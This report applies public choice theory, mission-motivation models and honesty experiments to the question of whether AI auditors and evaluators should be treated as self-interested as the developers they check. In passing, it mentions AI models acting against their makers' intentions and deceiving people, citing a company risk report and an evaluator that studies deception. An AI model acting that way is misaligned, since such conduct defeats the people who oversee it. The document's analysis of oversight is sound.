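# Should AI oversight assume that overseers are as self-interested as developers?

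## What does it mean to assume that overseers are self-interested?

AI oversight means checking the companies that build the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks that audits should cover into four groups: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI systems. Much of the argument for oversight starts from the companies' incentives. A firm racing its rivals to market has reasons to test too little and to judge the results too favourably, so someone else should check its models.

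Like developers, overseers have salaries, careers, reputations and opinions. The standard approach in public choice, the branch of economics that studies how political actors respond to information and incentives, is to model officials and inspectors with the same motives as the people they inspect. Whether AI oversight should make the same assumption depends a good deal on what the assumption means, which is less obvious than it looks.

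### Who checks AI developers

In this report, a developer is a company that builds frontier (the most capable) AI models. An overseer is anyone whose job is to check a developer. There are four kinds of overseer.

Internal safety teams work for the developer whose models they assess. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they typically assess first what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic, for example, publishes risk reports on its own models. In its report of 14 August 2026, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their makers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

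Evaluators are outside organisations that test what a model can do or tends to do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, is one of the best known, and it also reviews developers' arguments. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material from the company, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

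Auditors are outside organisations that check a company's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. AVERI, which works on frontier AI auditing, recently ran a double-blind test of Google's Gemini model. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google could not see the test questions and AVERI could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report.

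The main government bodies that test AI models are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), when CAISI tested a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the model was competitive on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported but did worse on a set of tests that CAISI had held back.

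These groups overlap. METR's review of a risk report is closer to an audit than to a test, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedding" outside evaluators in their labs with privileges like those of employees. Legislators are also creating a new type of body, the independent verification organization (IVO), which is private but licensed by the government to certify or audit AI developers. The field is about to grow quickly, because six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

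### Three claims under one name

Public choice economists assume what they call behavioral symmetry, which means that people in oversight or political roles have the same mix of motives as people in markets, so differences in conduct come from differences in incentives. Econlib's introduction to public choice says the claim "is not that motives are base." Shoppers and entrepreneurs often act generously, and officials often have real public purposes, but both groups also look after themselves. An inspector may want both to protect the public and to get promoted, and so may an engineer at the company under inspection.

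Some versions are stricter. Tilley, Brennan and Munger (2025), in *Behavioral symmetry*, write that people should be modelled as primarily self-interested, in politics as in markets. Thomas and Thomas (2024), in *Behavioral symmetry with humanomics*, also treat both sides alike, but give everyone fellow feeling and a wish to deserve praise. On the strict version, an AI overseer whom nobody watches will mostly serve herself. On the looser one, she will behave about as well as a developer's engineer would in her position, which could be quite well.

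When someone says that AI oversight should assume self-interested overseers, they could mean any of three things:

- The motive claim: overseers want the same kinds of things as people who work for developers, in roughly the same proportions.
- The incentive claim: an overseer's job rewards bad conduct as much as a developer's job does.
- The design claim: whoever writes the rules for oversight should write them as if one of the other two claims were true, whether or not it is.

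In a hypothetical case, an auditor leaves a well-paid job to start a small firm because she worries about AI safety. She cares far more about getting the answer right than about money. All of her firm's revenue comes from one client, the developer it audits. A week before a release, she finds that an important safeguard fails more often than the developer has stated. If she reports this, the developer could decline to renew the contract, and her six employees would then lose their jobs.

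The motive claim is false of this auditor, since her priorities are very different from those of a company chasing market share, but the incentive claim still holds because every reward available to her comes from writing the softer report. She may well write the honest one, but the developer can then hire someone else next year. If this happens often enough, the auditors who stay in business will be the ones who found less, so oversight can decay without anyone being corrupt.

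The motive claim can also hold when the incentive claim largely fails. An example is an auditor who is no less self-interested than the average product manager, but who earns a fixed salary from a fund that developers do not control, in a system where developers have no say over which auditor they get.

Behavioral symmetry is only a claim about motives, not about incentives. In a passage that DBx (2018) quotes on the blog Cafe Hayek, James Buchanan, who helped found public choice, holds the model of behavior constant between public and private roles, but adds that the structure of decision making can still change what people do by changing the constraints on their choices. Someone who assumes symmetry therefore still has to examine each overseer's incentives, which may be better or worse than the developer's.

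Some work on AI auditing looks only at incentives. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades an auditor's independence by who controls the auditor, without considering the auditor's character. Self-review ranks lowest, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line, and then by a separate organisation paid by the company it audits. The paper places most of today's third-party audits of algorithms at this level. An auditor whom some other party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, ranks highest.

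Accepting the design claim requires believing less than accepting either of the others. A bank can require two signatures on large payments without suspecting its clerks of theft. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) take roughly this position in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They point to forensic science, which had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions do not make anyone immune to bias. They want the rules for IVOs to treat bias "as a foreseeable condition to manage". Someone can accept all of this and still think most evaluators are unusually principled.

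The three claims also require different evidence. Studies of how people behave in different roles help assess the motive claim. Contracts, pay arrangements and career histories help assess the incentive claim. The design claim depends on which mistake is worse, guarding against overseers who did not need it or failing to guard against those who did.

### What an overseer can want

Self-interest covers more than money here, although money is the natural place to begin.

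The first reason an overseer may be self-interested is that the firm it inspects may choose and pay it, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under current plans for IVOs, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Brundage and colleagues note that forbidding payment by result does not solve the problem, because an auditor may still suspect that the next contract depends on a favourable finding. In other industries, rules on independence often start to apply when one client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor could find it hard to stay below that threshold.

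Equity is another financial interest. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in frontier AI companies, and former employees cannot easily sell their shares at short notice because many of those companies are private. An auditor who holds such shares loses money if her report lowers their price.

Overseers can also have a personal interest in the firms they oversee because of the revolving door, the movement of staff between the two. An evaluator who hopes to join a lab next year has a reason to avoid antagonizing its staff, and one who left a lab last year may be judging the work of friends.

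Access to models matters more in AI than in most industries. Evaluators cannot assess an unreleased model without access to it, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) observes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing it. This risk matters more to some organisations than to others. In a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the AI safety group Redwood writes that losing official relationships with developers would be unfortunate for the group but would not threaten its existence.

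Economists would use the term "side payment" for anything of value that a developer can give an overseer in return for a favourable finding, such as money, future work, a job or continued access. A side payment need not be illegal or explicit, and renewing the overseer's contract is enough to count as one.

Overseers also have interests that developers control less directly. They want status among people whose opinion they value, and in this field those people often work for the developers. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators who share professional and social networks with the staff of frontier companies and hold similar views about where the dangers lie. In public bodies, officials have strong reasons to preserve their budget, staff, discretion and jurisdiction, according to Econlib's introduction. Government testers also answer to a government. Dillingham, Pimpale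 and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, argue that testers in the US executive branch have no incentive to look for hidden model biases that favour that branch.

Last, an overseer can be attached to a cause. Someone who needs a finding to come out a certain way has a stake in it, whatever the reason. Calling this self-interest stretches the word, since a person who gives up income to prevent a catastrophe is hardly selfish in the everyday sense. Attachment to a cause may be the hardest interest to police. Kalkar and colleagues think disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but they leave political and ideological ones for further research.

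### Leniency and alarm

The familiar worry about overseers is regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence leads regulation to serve the industry against the public interest. Capture only makes overseers more lenient. The assumption that overseers are as self-interested as developers is broader, because several of the interests above can also push an overseer to exaggerate.

The blog post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* accuses evaluators of leniency. It complains that evaluation organisations consistently avoid mentioning the risk of human extinction, and it names METR, the UK institute and Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI models. A reader commenting on the post favours alarm instead. The commenter suggests that selectively sharing information that wakes people up to the danger is more cooperative than sharing unbiased information, but concedes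 that such reasoning is not a solid basis for decisions. Neither the post nor the comment shows that any evaluator has distorted a result, but the comment does show that some people who care about this work are tempted to raise alarm, and that doing so can feel like a duty.

Overseers can also have a financial incentive to raise alarm. An agency whose budget grows with the perceived danger benefits from frightening findings, and so does a consultancy that sells repairs for the faults it discovers. Under the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, an IVO could not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures, and it could not sell advice or remediation to the companies it evaluates.

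Some interests do not always bias an overseer in the same direction. An evaluator gains standing among a developer's engineers by being reasonable, but among people who fear the technology by being severe. Nobody can infer an overseer's motives from her conclusions, so readers have to judge a review by its argument. METR's critical verdict on Anthropic's report does not prove that METR has no interests of its own, and a mild verdict would not have proved that Anthropic had bought METR.

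### What is at stake in the choice

If the people who design AI oversight wrongly assume that overseers are self-interested, they will spend money on safeguards that nobody needs. The full scheme in Kalkar and colleagues' paper includes a body to license IVOs and inspect their work, a separately governed fund to assign and pay them, certifiers for individual evaluators, institutions to validate test methods, an arbitration authority, and panels to re-examine disputed findings. Many of these do not exist yet. The fund would also need an annual audit of its own and a public body to approve its budget. All of this takes money and skilled people away from testing models.

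They will also have turned away experts. Most of the expertise in frontier AI safety sits inside the companies that build the models, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). Outside those companies, Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that dedicated safety evaluation employed only a few hundred people full-time, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Excluding everyone who owns shares in a frontier company could leave too few qualified auditors. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors any direct stake in the company they audit but let others on the team keep theirs if they disclose it.

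If the designers wrongly assume good faith, overseers will miss failures, or see them and say little. This harm is harder to notice than the other two. To outsiders, a lenient report on a dangerous model can look the same as an honest report on a safe one, and the public often sees no report at all. For instance, AVERI's test of Gemini produced no safety score. There may be good reasons for that, but outsiders have no result to check.

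## Why do public choice theorists assume the same motives on both sides?

The idea that rules should assume bad motives is much older than public choice. In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume adopted a maxim from earlier political writers that whoever designs a government should suppose every man "a knave" who pursues only his private interest. Hume found it strange that the maxim could be true in politics and yet "false in fact".

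He attributed this to how people behave in groups. A sense of honour restrains someone acting alone, but members of a party know their own side will approve of whatever helps it, and they soon learn to ignore their opponents' complaints. Voting makes this worse, because if self-interest sways only the majority of an assembly, the whole assembly acts as though it had no honest members.

Hume himself thought people were generally more honest in private than in public life, so an official would be less honest than a shopkeeper. The contrast is less clear in AI, because the developer and the overseer are usually both organisations, each with staff who approve of one another.

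Hume's remedy was to consider each body's separate interest and divide power so that these interests serve the public. He did not think this required making each body fully independent of the others. The House of Commons had enough power to take over the whole British constitution, and in his view it held back partly because the Crown had so many offices to give its members. He admitted that people might call this corruption, but he thought some of it was necessary and wanted a discussion about how much.

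*The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962), one of the founding books of public choice, assumes much less than Hume's maxim does. The person in its models "may be egoist or altruist or any combination thereof". The book assumes only that different people want different things from collective decisions, and it adds stronger assumptions to make specific predictions. For example, two AI evaluators could both care only about preventing a catastrophe and still disagree over whether to publish a finding that would lose them access to the next model. They would need a rule for settling the disagreement even though neither is selfish.

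Conflicting aims alone don't justify assuming that overseers are self-interested. Public choice theorists have offered four arguments for that assumption, about consistency, fair comparison, selection and precaution, and these rest on quite different premises.

### Nobody changes character on taking office

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan make the case most fully in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They begin by arguing for consistency as a matter of method.

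Suppose an analyst assumes that a developer's staff chase market share while government testers seek the truth, and then concludes that government testing makes AI safer. She cannot tell whether the improvement comes from the institution or from the better motives she gave the testers. Brennan and Buchanan therefore hold motives constant across settings, and they expect anyone who assumes different motives to justify them. After Buchanan won the Nobel Prize in 1986, the broadcaster Alistair Cooke said more simply that politicians are "no different than the rest of us" (quoted by Tilley and colleagues).

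Consistency alone does not settle which motives to assume. As Brennan and Buchanan acknowledge, it does not determine the choice of model, so an analyst could treat everyone as a saint and still be consistent. Brennan and Buchanan also leave out, without refuting it, the view that people take on the character of their role, so that the same person is a statesman in office and a profit seeker in the market. They concede that ignoring this literature limits whom they can talk to. For AI oversight the omission is large, because much of the hope people place in professional auditors rests on the role changing the person.

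### Comparing like with like

The argument from fair comparison is that a real institution should be compared only with alternatives that could actually exist. In a passage that DBx (2026) reproduces in *Quotation of the Day*, the economist Viktor Vanberg describes how welfare economists compared real markets with perfect ones, found that the real ones failed, and took this as sufficient reason for the government to step in. Public choice economists replied that real politics also fails when measured against its own ideal. According to Vanberg, they concluded that comparisons with an ideal are useless in both cases, not that governments should leave markets alone.

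Brennan and Buchanan suspect that economists assume a benevolent government largely because the assumption is convenient. It lets an analyst go from "this outcome is bad" to "the government should change it" without asking who would make the change or why they would bother.

People can take the same shortcut with AI by comparing a real developer with an ideal overseer. Suppose a developer's own safety team catches 60 of every 100 serious flaws. A perfect outside auditor would report the other 40, but a real one, who has three weeks and hopes for another contract, might report only 10 of them. An argument for auditing that counts all 40 overstates the benefit. Finding ten more flaws may still be well worth the auditor's fee, so a fair comparison can easily favour oversight.

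### Who wants the job

The argument from selection is about who becomes an overseer. Brennan and Buchanan argue that if a monopoly were auctioned, the person who planned to exploit it most fully would be among the highest bidders, and that political offices similarly tend to go to people who value power highly. This differs from Lord Acton's dictum that power corrupts, because here the office-holder already valued power highly before taking office.

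A self-interested overseer need not be greedy. Brennan and Buchanan include people who want power for personal projects, "be these moral or otherwise". An AI testing body that could delay a release would appeal to people with strong views about which models should be released, and many of them would accept a pay cut to work there. A post with little authority that often leads to a job at a developer would appeal to different people. One organisation could therefore attract alarmed staff and another lenient staff.

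The argument that oversight attracts unusual people is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that overseers and developers have the same motives. If the argument is right, overseers do not have the same mix of motives as everyone else, and an analyst who models them as ordinary is mistaken. Brennan and Buchanan support the argument with an analogy to an auction, but give no data on who seeks office.

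Brennan and Buchanan make a related argument, taken from Thomas Hobbes, that a few selfish people can change how everyone else behaves. In their example, two people each choose whether to cooperate or act selfishly. Acting selfishly gains the first person $1 if the other cooperates and $20 if the other does not. She is mildly altruistic and values a dollar in the other's pocket at ten cents, which is enough to make her give up the $1 gain but not the $20 one. She therefore cooperates only if she expects the other to do the same, and on their figures she needs to expect this of 90% of the people she meets. If only 80% are decent, everyone may end up acting selfishly.

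AI auditors could be in this position. An auditor might be willing to insist on full access to a model if her competitors did too, but settle for less because she expects one of them to give way.

### Guarding against the bad ones

The precautionary argument supports only the design claim, which is about how to write the rules. Brennan and Buchanan compare writing rules to drafting a builder's contract. A customer hires a builder only if his reputation suggests he is honest, but her lawyer still drafts the contract as if he were dishonest, because the contract is there to protect her if he is. The argument doesn't settle whether the contract is worth the lawyer's fee.

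Brennan and Buchanan published an earlier version of this defence in 1981 as *The Normative Purpose of Economic "Science": Rediscovery of an Eighteenth Century Method*. The later chapter adds a mathematical reason for pessimism. If half of all monopolists charge the most profitable price and the other half charge the competitive price out of public spirit, the best single prediction of a monopolist's price is halfway between the two. But using that halfway price to estimate the damage from monopoly gives too low a figure, because the damage grows with the square of the gap between actual and ideal output.

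The same arithmetic works for overseers. Let the harm an overseer does be the square of her deviation from duty, and suppose that half of overseers deviate by 0 and half by 10. The average overseer deviates by 5, which predicts a harm of 25. In fact half of them do no harm and the other half do 100 each, so the true average is 50. In general:

average harm = (average deviation)² + variance of the deviations

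Here both terms are 25. The variance measures how much overseers differ, so an analyst who plans for the average overseer makes a larger error when the variance is higher. If every overseer deviated by exactly 5, she would make no error.

This argument does not justify modelling every overseer as Hume's knave. A hypothetical overseer who did the average harm of 50 would deviate by about 7.1, which is more than the average deviation of 5 but less than the worst case of 10. Brennan and Buchanan likewise say only that the right model is somewhat closer to the worst case than average behaviour is.

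The result also depends on harm growing faster as conduct gets worse. Brennan and Buchanan derive this from ordinary demand curves, but it may not hold for a safety review. Suppose a slightly softened report is enough to get a dangerous model released, and softening it further makes no difference. Harm is then 0 for an honest overseer and, say, 50 for anyone who deviates by more than 3. The average overseer, at 5, would cause a harm of 50, but the true average harm is 25, so planning for her would be too pessimistic. When a review ends in a single yes or no, this pattern of harm seems at least as plausible as the squared version.

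There is a simpler form of the precautionary argument that avoids this difficulty. Suppose the people designing an oversight system can either trust the overseer or guard against her, with these losses:

| | Overseer is dutiful | Overseer is self-interested |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting design | 0 | 100 |
| Guarded design | 10 | 30 |

The guarded design always loses 10, and it loses a further 20 if the overseer is self-interested. If the chance of a self-interested overseer is *p*, the expected loss is 100*p* for the trusting design and 10 + 20*p* for the guarded one. The two are equal when *p* is 1 in 8, and the guarded design is better when *p* is higher. Someone who believes four in five overseers are dutiful should still choose the guarded design, because its expected loss is 14, compared with 20 for the trusting one.

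The threshold is the cost of the guard divided by the loss it prevents, here 10 divided by 80. If the guard cost 40, guarding would make sense only when overseers were more likely than not to be self-interested. So precaution does not justify every safeguard. Brennan and Buchanan accept this when they discuss a balanced-budget amendment to the constitution, which would restrain spendthrift politicians but might also stop well-meaning ones from steadying the economy. The calculation also assumes that guarding leaves *p* unchanged, which is wrong if treating people as suspects weakens their sense of duty, an effect called crowding out.

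Brennan and Buchanan also restrict the use of the pessimistic model. In a 1988 article excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), they call it "hardheaded, realistic, indeed cynical" and defend it on moral grounds when the purpose is to improve the rules. The model does not justify accusing a particular evaluator of distorting a result.

### Experts, and honest mistakes

Hume was writing about members of parliament, and Brennan and Buchanan mostly about politicians, but AI overseers are closer to scientists. In *Escape from Democracy*, Levy and Peart conclude that experts have their own interests to consider as well as the public's. They dispute the view that the public chooses the goals and experts simply find the best means, which leads many people who distrust politicians to trust experts. They base their conclusion on cases in which trusting experts turned out disastrously,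 including eugenics, central economic planning and regulators' use of security ratings. The ratings case is the closest to AI auditing, because there too public regulators relied on private assessors' judgments.

Some economists have extended the assumption of symmetry from motives to mistakes. Behavioural economists often argue that governments should intervene because consumers reason badly. *Reapplying Behavioral Symmetry*, an article in the journal *Public Choice*, objects that this argument works only if the experts who design the interventions reason better than consumers do. If experts make mistakes too, any policy has to take account of those mistakes.

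Gayer and Viscusi (2015) argue in *Behavioral Public Choice* that US agencies that calculate risks for a living tend to overestimate small risks, as people generally do. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives a hypothetical person's exposure to a chemical the same weight as a real population's. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, criticised the agency over a clean-up meant to protect children who might eat contaminated dirt, though the site was an uninhabited swamp. In Gayer and Viscusi's view, the Food and Drug Administration gives more weight to a drug's possible harms than to its possible benefits, so patients wait longer for useful drugs.

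None of these officials had to be bribed or selfish to act as they did. But an official might also have a career reason to fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one, so it is not always clear which kind of symmetry is at work. The difference matters when designing oversight. Paying AI evaluators from a fund that developers do not control gives them one less reason to please developers, but it does not stop them from sincerely overrating a vivid danger or trusting a familiar test too much. Having a second team repeat some of the work could catch both problems, provided it does not share the first team's habits of thought.

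### Do people in politics really behave this way?

Critics have long disputed the assumption that people are as self-interested in politics as they are in markets. Steven Kelman argued for the importance of public spirit in *Making Public Policy: A Hopeful View of American Government* (reviewed in Spicer 1988, *Self-interest, Public Spirit and Public Policy*). In *Self-Interest and Public Interest in Western Politics* (1991), a book-length survey of the evidence, Leif Lewin found that in most studies voters cared mainly about the economy of the whole country, and that research did not support the theory that bureaucrats try to maximise their budgets.

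Munger (2011), himself a public choice theorist, accepts Lewin's evidence on voters and politicians in *Self-Interest and Public Interest*. He calls the purely self-interested person of economic theory "a sociopath", and says no society could survive if its members were always calculating whether they could get away with cheating. But he defends self-interest as an "ideal type", a deliberate simplification that analysts compare with the world. He cites David Mayhew's 1974 study of the US Congress as an example to follow. Mayhew did not believe that members of Congress cared only about re-election, but he asked what Congress would look like if they did, and found that it would look almost exactly like the real one.

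Munger concedes less about bureaucrats. He points out that US federal spending per person, after inflation, rose from about $5,500 in 1970 to $12,300 in 2010. He admits that voters may have wanted the increase, so this is weak evidence about motives. He argues more convincingly that budgets can grow without anyone being selfish. An official who believes in her agency's work will ask for more money, and the legislators who supervise her are often the ones who value that work most. The head of an AI testing institute who sincerely thought the world needed far more testing would behave much like one who just wanted to run a bigger institute.

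Donald Green and Ian Shapiro's *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994) made a broader attack, on the whole practice of explaining politics with models of people who pursue their goals efficiently. According to Johnson's summary in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory* (1996), they charge that theorists adjust their explanations after the fact, test them badly, and retreat from subjects where the tests go wrong. Shapiro's shorter piece, *A Model That Pretends to Explain Everything*, uses voting as an example. An egoist would not vote, because one vote almost never changes the result, yet millions of people do. Theorists can reply that voters are satisfying their sense of civic virtue, but that makes the theory banal.

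This charge is serious when self-interest is defined broadly. If money, status and devotion to a cause all count, an overseer could do anything and still look self-interested. Theorists can answer the charge by specifying in advance which interest is at work and what it should lead her to do. For example, evidence could refute the claim that an auditor will understate a client's failures because she depends on that client alone.

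Johnson sees "a kernel of truth" in Green and Shapiro's attack but thinks it fails, mainly because they offer no rival theory. Munger agrees. He recalls that the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle cited the first rule of wing-walking, never to let go of one thing before having hold of another, and that Green and Shapiro answered that they would like some assurance that the plane was flying. Their answer seems better for oversight, because someone writing rules for AI auditors needs to know how often auditors bend their findings, and the lack of a better general theory of politics is not evidence of that.

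A study by Green and a co-author, which Johnson discusses, comes closer to the evidence she needs. It looked at white Americans' opposition to court-ordered busing, which sent children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to end racial segregation. Self-interest had little or no effect on people's attitudes to busing, but it helped to predict who joined the protests. Johnson suggests that this is because people give up little by expressing an opinion in a survey. Munger reports a similar point from Gordon Tullock, that many people vote to help the poor because doing so requires almost no sacrifice, but few give more than 5% of their income to charity. On this evidence, people's principles are real, but they act on them less when doing so requires a larger sacrifice.

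### What the evidence leaves standing

This dispute doesn't affect the demand for fair comparison, which doesn't depend on people being selfish. Munger notes that even if every voter cared only about the public interest, most would still know very little about policy. Similarly, an entirely selfless evaluator with two weeks and limited access will miss things, and anyone arguing for oversight has to allow for that.

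The consistency argument still places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that people's motives differ between roles. Evidence that people are often public-spirited in politics does not refute it, since they may be equally public-spirited at work or in a shop. That evidence does count against Tilley and colleagues' strict version of symmetry, if that version is meant to describe how people behave. To refute symmetry in general, a critic would have to show that the same sort of people behave better in one role than in another when they would give up as much by being honest in either. Voting cannot show this, because people give up so little by voting.

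The selection argument had little evidence behind it from the start, and studies of voters don't add any. It is still a reasonable guess about who takes oversight jobs, and career histories could test it.

The precautionary argument holds up well, since it needs only some overseers to be self-interested and none of the critics denies that some are. But how much guarding it justifies depends on how many are, and we can't estimate that number from Munger's ideal type. If 1 in 20 AI overseers would bend a finding, the trusting design in the example above is better, but if 1 in 4 would, it is much worse. Asking overseers about their principles is a poor way to find out which figure is closer because, as with busing, people can profess principles without giving anything up. How overseers acted when an honest finding would have lost them a client, a job or access to a model is much better evidence.

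## What is the case for treating overseers differently?

How much AI oversight should guard against its own overseers depends on what share of them would distort a finding. Critics of behavioral symmetry make two independent claims about that share. The first is that it may be lower among overseers than among developers' staff, because oversight attracts different people and holds them to different norms. The second is that it can change, and that rules that treat overseers as suspects increase it.

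### People who care about the mission

An employee who wants what her employer wants needs less watching and less pay. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, work out how much less. In their model, an employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses her effort, *e*, which is also the probability of success, at a cost to herself of *e*²/2. The employer cannot see her effort, so he can only reward her with a bonus, *b*, if the project succeeds. Success is worth *π* to him. If she believes in the mission, success is also worth *θ* to her, on top of her pay. She then does best by choosing

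e = b + θ

so a unit of belief in the mission produces as much effort as a unit of bonus. As long as she has no attractive offer elsewhere and values success less than the employer does, his best bonus is

b = (π − θ) / 2

When *π* is 0.6, a worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time, while a worker with a *θ* of 0.2 gets a bonus of only 0.2 but succeeds 40% of the time. If a worker values success at least as much as the employer does, the employer doesn't need to offer a bonus.

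The size of *θ* depends on whom she works for. A worker gets the full benefit from an employer who shares her mission, less from one with a different mission, and none from one who only wants profit. So an evaluator who wants to know whether models are safe might work evenings at a non-profit for that reason, but do no more than her contract requires at a commercial testing firm.

This is weaker support for trusting overseers than it appears. The worker in the model can be lazy, but she cannot lie about the result, because the employer sees whether the project succeeded. The main worry about a person who evaluates AI systems is that she will soften her findings. The employer in the model can also tell which workers share his mission, which is much harder in practice.

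The mission can also cause problems. Someone who joined an evaluator to prove that models are dangerous would work hard for little money, but her reports might become more alarming the harder she worked. Besley and Ghatak warn that an organisation whose staff all share a mission tends to resist change, and that staff in public bodies can lose motivation when politicians impose a new mission. If a government testing body hired people who wanted to study catastrophic risks and a later government told them to study something else, they could become less reliable.

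In public administration research, James Perry and Lois Wise described a similar idea in *The Motivational Bases of Public Service* (1990): "public service motivation", a disposition to respond to motives found mainly in public institutions. They expected people with more of it to seek public jobs, and organisations that employ such people to rely less on financial incentives. But the motives they list include attachment to a particular programme and the wish to advocate for a special interest, as well as duty and compassion. An official could therefore have strong public service motivation, in their sense, and still be far from impartial.

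### Norms and reputation

Overseers could also differ from developers' staff because their job changes them. Brennan and Buchanan set this possibility aside, but there is some evidence that a job can make people less honest. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014), asked 128 employees of a large bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with $20 at stake on each toss. Employees who had just answered questions about their everyday lives reported winning 51.6% of the tosses, while those who had just answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58.2%. Rahwan and colleagues later repeated the experiment with bankers in other countries and did not find the effect.

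If professional roles affect honesty, they can lower it as well as raise it, depending largely on what colleagues admire. AI evaluation has no common licence or training. Its norms are still forming among people who often know the developers' staff socially, so it is too early to rely on those norms.

Reputation, by contrast, also influences selfish people. Suppose an auditor could win a $1 million contract by writing a lenient report, but would lose $5 million of other work if anyone exposed her. Honesty then earns her more on average whenever the chance of exposure is above 20%. This calculation bears only on the incentive claim. It doesn't assume that she is principled, so someone who believes in symmetry can accept it entirely.

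An auditor's concern for its reputation protects the public less when poor work is unlikely to be exposed, as when reports are confidential. The protection also depends on who hires the auditor. If developers do, a reputation for being reasonable could bring an auditor more work than a reputation for being strict.

### Dishonest recruits in India, honest ones in Denmark

Brennan and Buchanan had no data on who seeks public office. Two experiments have since provided some, using similar methods, but they reached opposite results.

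Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, recruited 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private, wrote down the results, and earned more for higher numbers. Honest rolls should total about 147, and should reach 173 only about 1% of the time. About a third of the students reported totals of at least 173, though nobody could prove that any one student had lied.

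Students who reported totals above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to say they wanted a government job, though that result is significant only at the 10% level. The evidence is stronger when the totals themselves are used instead of a split at the median. Each standard deviation increase in a student's total was associated with a 4.2-point increase in the chance of preferring government work, which is significant at the 1% level. In another task, students divided 50 rupees between themselves and a charity, and those who kept more were more likely to prefer the public sector.

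Rolling a die is very different from working in a government office, so Hanna and Wang checked whether the task predicted behavior at work. They gave it to 165 government nurses, paying them in sweets because they could not pay officials in cash. Researchers had already recorded these nurses' attendance in surprise visits over about two years. Nurses with totals above the median were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent when they should have been working.

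In Denmark, which regularly ranks as the least corrupt country in the world, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the reverse. Their subjects were 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 40 rounds, a student thought of a number from one to six, watched a die roll on a screen, and then reported the number she had thought of. She won 2 kroner, about 33 US cents, if it matched. An honest player wins one round in six, so the researchers could estimate how often each student cheated:

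cheat rate = 6/5 × (wins/40 − 1/6)

The researchers estimated cheating from reported wins, so someone who reported 20 wins had an estimated cheat rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices, out of eight, cheated 36% of the time on average, compared with 46% for everyone else. The gap also appeared when the researchers replaced career rankings with a standard questionnaire on public service motivation, based on Perry and Wise's work.

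Hanna and Wang's model of career choice helps explain why the results differ so much. In the model, people compare a private wage, which rises with ability, with a government wage, which is fixed but which dishonest officials can add to. Where officials can easily add to their wages, government jobs appeal to dishonest people. In Denmark, officials have fewer chances to do so, and private employers pay graduates like these about 5,000 kroner ($833) a month more to start, so people who mainly want money go elsewhere.

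Barfort and colleagues tested the pay part of this explanation by asking students to choose between public and private jobs at nine different wage gaps. As public pay rose, the group choosing the public sector became less honest on average. Once public pay was at least 10,000 kroner a month above private pay, that group cheated more than the group choosing the private sector. The experiment did not vary the chances for corruption, so it could not test whether those matter too, and the job choices were hypothetical.

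These studies make the comparison that research on voters could not. Everyone in each study played the same game for the same stakes, so differences in behavior came from the people rather than their incentives. The results are evidence against the motive claim and also against the opposite view, that people who choose public service are more honest, at least as general laws. Which group is more honest seems to depend on what the job offers.

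The Danish students who wanted to work in public administration were the more honest group, but they still cheated in more than a third of rounds, for 33 cents a time, when they knew nobody could catch them.

### Who would become an AI evaluator

AI evaluation today is probably more like the Danish civil service than the Indian one. Many evaluators could earn more at a developer, and their work offers few chances to take bribes. If the Danish pattern holds, these conditions should keep away people who mainly want money.

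But a job at a developer can be worth far more than an evaluator's salary, so someone who plans to get one could accept a few years of low pay as an investment. A testing body could therefore attract both unusually principled people and unusually strategic ones, and the difference between them would not show in its average level of honesty.

The mix of evaluators could also change quickly. People who joined when the field employed a few hundred accepted modest pay and uncertain careers. Once developers have to hire auditors, the work will be steadier and probably better paid, and large professional firms will want some of it. Evidence that the first evaluators were honest would then be a poor guide to the people who do most of the work later. Keeping pay low would be a bad way to prevent this, since it makes the developer's job offer more tempting.

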